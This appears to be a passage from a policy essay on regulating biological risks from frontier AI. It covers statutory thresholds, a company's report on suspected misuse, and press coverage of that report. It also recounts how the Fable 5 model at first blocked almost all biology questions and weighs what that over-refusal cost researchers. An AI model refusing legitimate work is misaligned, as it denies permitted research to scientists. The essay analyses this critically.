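These results inform companies and ministers but do not automatically lead to any action, because neither government testing body can stop a release based on a test result. Unlike the companies, government testers can share findings with intelligence agencies, which know something about who might want a chemical or biological weapon.

### Whether to put thresholds in statute

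A statute is harder to undo than a company's voluntary commitment or an executive order. Anthropic and OpenAI can rewrite their own frameworks, and President Trump ended Biden's reporting threshold by executive order. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) argues that DNA suppliers will hesitate to invest in screening if the rules may change with each administration.

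Legislation can also solve a problem that voluntary frameworks cannot, because it binds competitors. Each company might prefer that all of them take a costly precaution, yet refuse to take it alone. Anthropic, for example, stopped promising some of its strongest safeguards because it could not be sure that rivals would match them.

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a legislative framework that, according to the Congressional Research Service, covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control of AI systems and automated research. Developers would have to test their models for catastrophic risks, reduce those risks, publish their findings and answer to a government agency. A second part deals with society's ability to withstand biological and cyber threats. The duty to reduce risks would go further than California's law, which mainly requires companies to follow their own plans. Anthropic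 already does much of what it proposes, so the new costs would fall more heavily on its competitors, which is a reason to examine the details but not to reject the idea.

The dispute in Congress is largely over how far federal law should override state AI laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who are from opposite parties, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Its rules for the most powerful models closely follow those of California and New York, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. But it would also override many state AI laws, in line with President Trump's wish for a single "minimally burdensome" national standard. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, thought such a standard would need a bipartisan compromise. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft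 the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed the override. By mid-November, Congress had passed no such law.

One argument against statutory thresholds is that they go out of date quickly. Suppose that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year. A model that takes 10^26 calculations to train today would, after three years, take less than 4 × 10^24 and fall below even the European threshold, with its abilities unchanged. To address this problem, California's legislators told the state's technology department to review the law's definitions every year from 2027. The review covers which models and companies are subject to the law, but not the definition of catastrophic risk, and the department can only recommend changes. A better design might set the aim in statute and let an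 agency update the technical figures, as Americans for Responsible Innovation suggests for screening.

Rules can also burden harmless research. Suppose that one proposal in 1,000 is dangerous, and that reviewers flag 95% of the dangerous proposals and 5% of the harmless ones. Of 10,000 proposals, they would flag about 509, and about 500 of those would be harmless. Under the July policy, the independent panel aims to give its advice within 90 days, and most of the proposals delayed by its review would be harmless. Specialists quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) feared that the policy could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The AI laws impose a much lighter burden, because they apply to a handful of rich companies and mainly require documents.

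Secrecy is the hardest objection to answer, because the best evidence that a model has crossed a weapons threshold is a detailed account of what it can do, which nobody should publish. California lets developers redact their reports for public safety or to protect trade secrets, provided they describe and justify what they removed and keep the full version for five years. It also exempts incident reports and assessments of internal use from its public records law. These precautions are sensible, but a company could also use them to hide a weak argument.

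Secrecy also makes thresholds harder to enforce in court. Anthropic and OpenAI both added safeguards when they could not rule out that a model was dangerous. To punish a developer for crossing a threshold, a state would need stronger proof than that, and might have to show a judge the evidence. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring the developer to show an agency, in confidence, that its model is below the threshold or that its safeguards are good enough. The agency would need staff who can judge the evidence, and the public would have to trust a conclusion it cannot check.

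## Misuse that companies have reported

Someone who asks a company's chatbot for help with a weapon leaves a record with the company, so the company may notice an attempt that no police force or intelligence agency knows about. Such records could help estimate the chance that someone tries, which is the part of the DHS risk equation that capability tests leave out.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, released in September 2026, covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Much of the report concerns cyberattacks, fraud and propaganda, but one section describes five cases of possible biological misuse. Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no private company had published evidence of this kind before.

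### Who the users were and what Anthropic did

The users in the biology cases were working scientists in places where Anthropic does not offer its service, and Anthropic linked much of their research to state programmes or institutions. It banned the accounts and used what it had learned to improve its safeguards. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries. Anthropic wrote of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm", and added that identifying them could put them in danger.

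Anthropic could ban users without establishing their intent. Using Claude from an unsupported country breaks the company's rules whatever the user asks, and in some of the cases Anthropic gave this as the reason for the ban. Such a rule allows early action, as did the 2001 change in American law on possessing biological agents, but it makes the number of bans a poor measure of how many users were dangerous. One banned operator regained access within days.

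The same rule makes some of the suspicious behaviour hard to interpret. A scientist in an unsupported country has to hide their location to use Claude, even for help with statistics, so hiding it reveals little about the project. Anthropic also found that some users had obscured the purpose of their research. This is a stronger reason for suspicion, though scientists also avoid disclosing unpublished results and officially sensitive work.

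Anthropic took the cases as evidence that state actors of concern are associated with significant dual-use research, and that people doing this research want American AI models badly enough to break the rules. It did not take them as evidence that Claude was contributing to an imminent biological threat. The cases support Anthropic's conclusion reasonably well, but under the FBI's test for threats, they mostly show technical ability and contain little evidence about resolve.

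These users also fit poorly with the threat model behind many of Anthropic's safeguards, because they had more in common with the trained team in CB-2 than with the novice in CB-1. The company had designed the classifiers on the models involved mainly to keep novices from getting help with known weapons. It found that the classifiers worked well in the areas they were built to guard. In other cases they let most of the work through, as intended, because the research could also have led to medicines.

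### How the press described it

Anthropic described people using its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". The Associated Press kept the word "could" in its story, which the broadcaster WDBO published online as *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons*. The Washington Examiner left the word out of *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* and wrote in the opening sentence that researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons".

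The two wordings mean very different things. Research that could support a weapon includes a great deal of work that will only ever produce a vaccine. Developing a weapon implies a purpose, and the Biological Weapons Convention separates banned from permitted work by its purpose. The Examiner therefore accused the scientists of something that Anthropic had expressly declined to allege. A smaller problem is the word "blocked" in the Associated Press headline, since Anthropic's classifiers had let much of the work through before the company banned the accounts.

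Anthropic is partly to blame. It put the cases under the heading of biological "misuse", in a document that begins by describing "threat actors" who tried to use Claude for "malicious activity". The statement about intent comes much later in the 154-page document. A reporter on a deadline could easily miss it, and a reader who sees only the headline won't see it at all.

### Why harmful research can look legitimate

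Scientists often have to work with something dangerous to protect people from it. To make a live vaccine, they grow the pathogen it is meant to protect against. Anthropic also gives the example of captopril, a medicine for high blood pressure whose discovery depended on isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure collapse. A question that a medical team and a weapons team would both ask is no evidence of which team is asking.

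Investigators can look at the wider context instead, such as who funds the work, where it takes place and how a project changes over several weeks. Even an honest researcher may not know what the work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists. Most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive research because their superiors had not told them its purpose. According to Ken Alibek, a senior official who defected in 1992, some learned the real purpose only after promotion to an inner circle.

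Anthropic also argues that openly stated malice is often a sign of an unsophisticated user, because a capable one would disguise the project as ordinary science. This is plausible, and it is a reason for companies to examine the context of a conversation, but it is easy to take too far. If an innocent-looking conversation counts as a possible sign of skilful deception, no biologist can ever look innocent. The argument doesn't justify thinking worse of people because their questions look normal.

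### What caution cost users of Fable 5

A company that cannot tell harmful questions from harmless ones can refuse both, which is roughly what Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5. When it released the model to the public in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology questions because its tests suggested that the model could give significant uplift to a malicious user. According to the South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026), Anthropic had previously given access only to organisations such as the US government because the model was so good at finding software flaws.

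HLTH (2026) reported that the system passed blocked questions to a less capable model, at first Claude Opus 4.8. This was less disruptive than a refusal, but users were still annoyed. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* described a swift backlash from AI researchers. The timing was awkward because Anthropic was promoting the model's abilities in drug discovery while most people could not use it for biology.

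Anthropic had expected the frustration. It argued that the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. Releasing Fable 5 with the block let programmers and lawyers use it in the meantime, and left biologists no worse off than a delay would have. This is a good defence of a temporary block, but it would not justify a permanent one, because the harm to medicine grows the longer researchers have to use a weaker model.

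On 7 August, about two months after the launch, Anthropic narrowed the block. It had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should catch, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In testing, about 85% fewer biology questions went to the weaker model. People could now ask Fable 5 to explain a laboratory result or a symptom, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. But subjects such as virology and toxicology remained off limits, as Constantin (2026) noted in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

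The 85% drop in redirections is an overall figure, so it doesn't show how much the change helped scientists. Suppose 1,000 questions were being redirected each hour, 900 about everyday health and 100 from professional researchers. If the new classifier lets through 850 of the health questions and none of the researchers' questions, redirections fall by 85% but the researchers gain nothing. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

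The figure also covers only harmless requests that were wrongly flagged. Anthropic checked that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it did not publish how often the old and new versions missed such requests. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell whether the classifier became more accurate or merely more permissive. Anthropic's explanation suggests that it mostly became more accurate, since the company described in detail the harmless uses it exempted and said it kept a safety margin around the dangerous ones.

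The September report also doesn't provide enough evidence to judge whether the original block's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. None of the biology cases involved Fable 5. The block may have worked, or Fable 5 may have been too new, since it was available for less than three months of the period the report covers.

### Access for vetted researchers

Anthropic and OpenAI have started vetting users for access to answers they still block by default. They check who is asking, rather than trying to work out the purpose of each question, and relax the safeguards for approved users. Anthropic now believes this is the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities, because a classifier cannot reliably infer what a user intends.

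OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI reviews their governance and their biosafety and security controls before giving them a less restricted service. The terms in OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* limit that service to legitimate work that the institution has authorised and described in its approved application. OpenAI acknowledges that its ordinary safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

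Anthropic's version reached most scientists later than the narrower block did. In late August, Anthropic still limited biology and chemistry researchers to its Opus models, according to its *Expanding support for scientists*. It was setting up a programme with the US government for access to its stronger Mythos models, and had enrolled the first participants. It has since created a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved professionals more permissive safeguards for biology. By November, vetted organisations could apply for its latest model through such programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

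Vetting users, much as DNA suppliers check their customers, is probably the best available way to deal with harmful research that looks like legitimate research. It works less well against insiders. The Justice Department concluded that a scientist at an Army research institute had sent the 2001 anthrax letters, and such an institute would presumably pass any company's checks. A company therefore still needs to monitor approved users, even if it blocks less of what they do.

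Vetting also favours scientists at large, well-connected institutions. A capable researcher at a small laboratory may have no service agreement and nobody to certify the laboratory's security. For scientists abroad, the decision can depend more on their government's reputation than on their own work. Many of the users in the September report would probably fail on those grounds, while an American team with a similar project might pass. That difference is defensible if the main danger is a state weapons programme, but much less so if it is a laboratory accident or the publication of dangerous results.

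These are political judgments as well as technical ones. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that AI companies were making "value judgments at societal scale without any kind of democratic or deliberative oversight". The US government's role in Anthropic's programme gives elected officials some influence, but this may not reassure foreign scientists.

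### What reported cases can show about risk

Anthropic chose which cases to publish and wrote that they "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel examples it had found, so they are not a representative sample of what its users do. It also had interests at stake. The Associated Press noted that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the cases support the vetting programmes it was already building. Still, a company gains little by admitting that its product helped with worrying research. The cases may be accurate, but outsiders cannot check them because Anthropic withheld the identities of those involved.

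Five cases are also too few to show how common misuse is, because the share that Anthropic detects is unknown. If it detects half of all such projects, there were about ten, but if it detects one in a hundred, there were about 500. A longer list next year could mean that misuse had increased, that detection had improved or that Claude had more users. Each case is also only a suspicion and may prove unfounded, as did thousands of the reports that the FBI responded to in autumn 2001.

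The closest thing to a rate comes from Anthropic's search of 30 days of activity associated with what it called adversarial state institutions. Anthropic found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable dual-use potential. If "most" means more than half, at most about 17 were worrying, even in a group that Anthropic had picked out for attention. The result can't be extended to users elsewhere, because Anthropic did not search their activity in the same way. Multiplying 35 by 12 would not give a yearly total either, because a project that lasted all year would be counted 12 times.

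Anthropic could make later reports more useful by repeating the same search at regular intervals and publishing how many accounts it examined, how it selected them and how many it cleared. Readers could then see a trend, even without knowing the true total. It would be even better if several companies collected figures in the same way, because one company cannot see what people ask another's models.

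The absence of attacks does not by itself show that the danger is small. The table shows how likely four years without a successful AI-assisted attack would be if such attacks happened at a steady average rate. Four years is roughly the time since ChatGPT appeared.

| Average time between successful attacks | Chance of none in four years |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 2% |
| 10 years | 67% |
| 200 years | 98% |
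| 500 years | 99% |

Four years without a known attack would be strong evidence against an average of one attack a year. They would hardly help distinguish between the rates in the last two rows, which are those with and without a model in the earlier example where AI multiplied the chance of success by 2.5. A year with no known AI-assisted attack may also have had one, because doctors might mistake a deliberate outbreak for a natural one, and investigators might never learn that an attacker had used AI.

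Failed attempts are more common than successes, so a record of them would reveal a change sooner, but perhaps not soon enough. In the same example, people made 0.2 attempts a year, which gives a 45% chance of seeing none in four years. If the rate doubled, the chance would still be 20%, so even a complete record could miss the increase. Companies can see much earlier steps, such as a researcher asking for help with a plan. These are common enough to count, but most of the people who take them are doing ordinary science.
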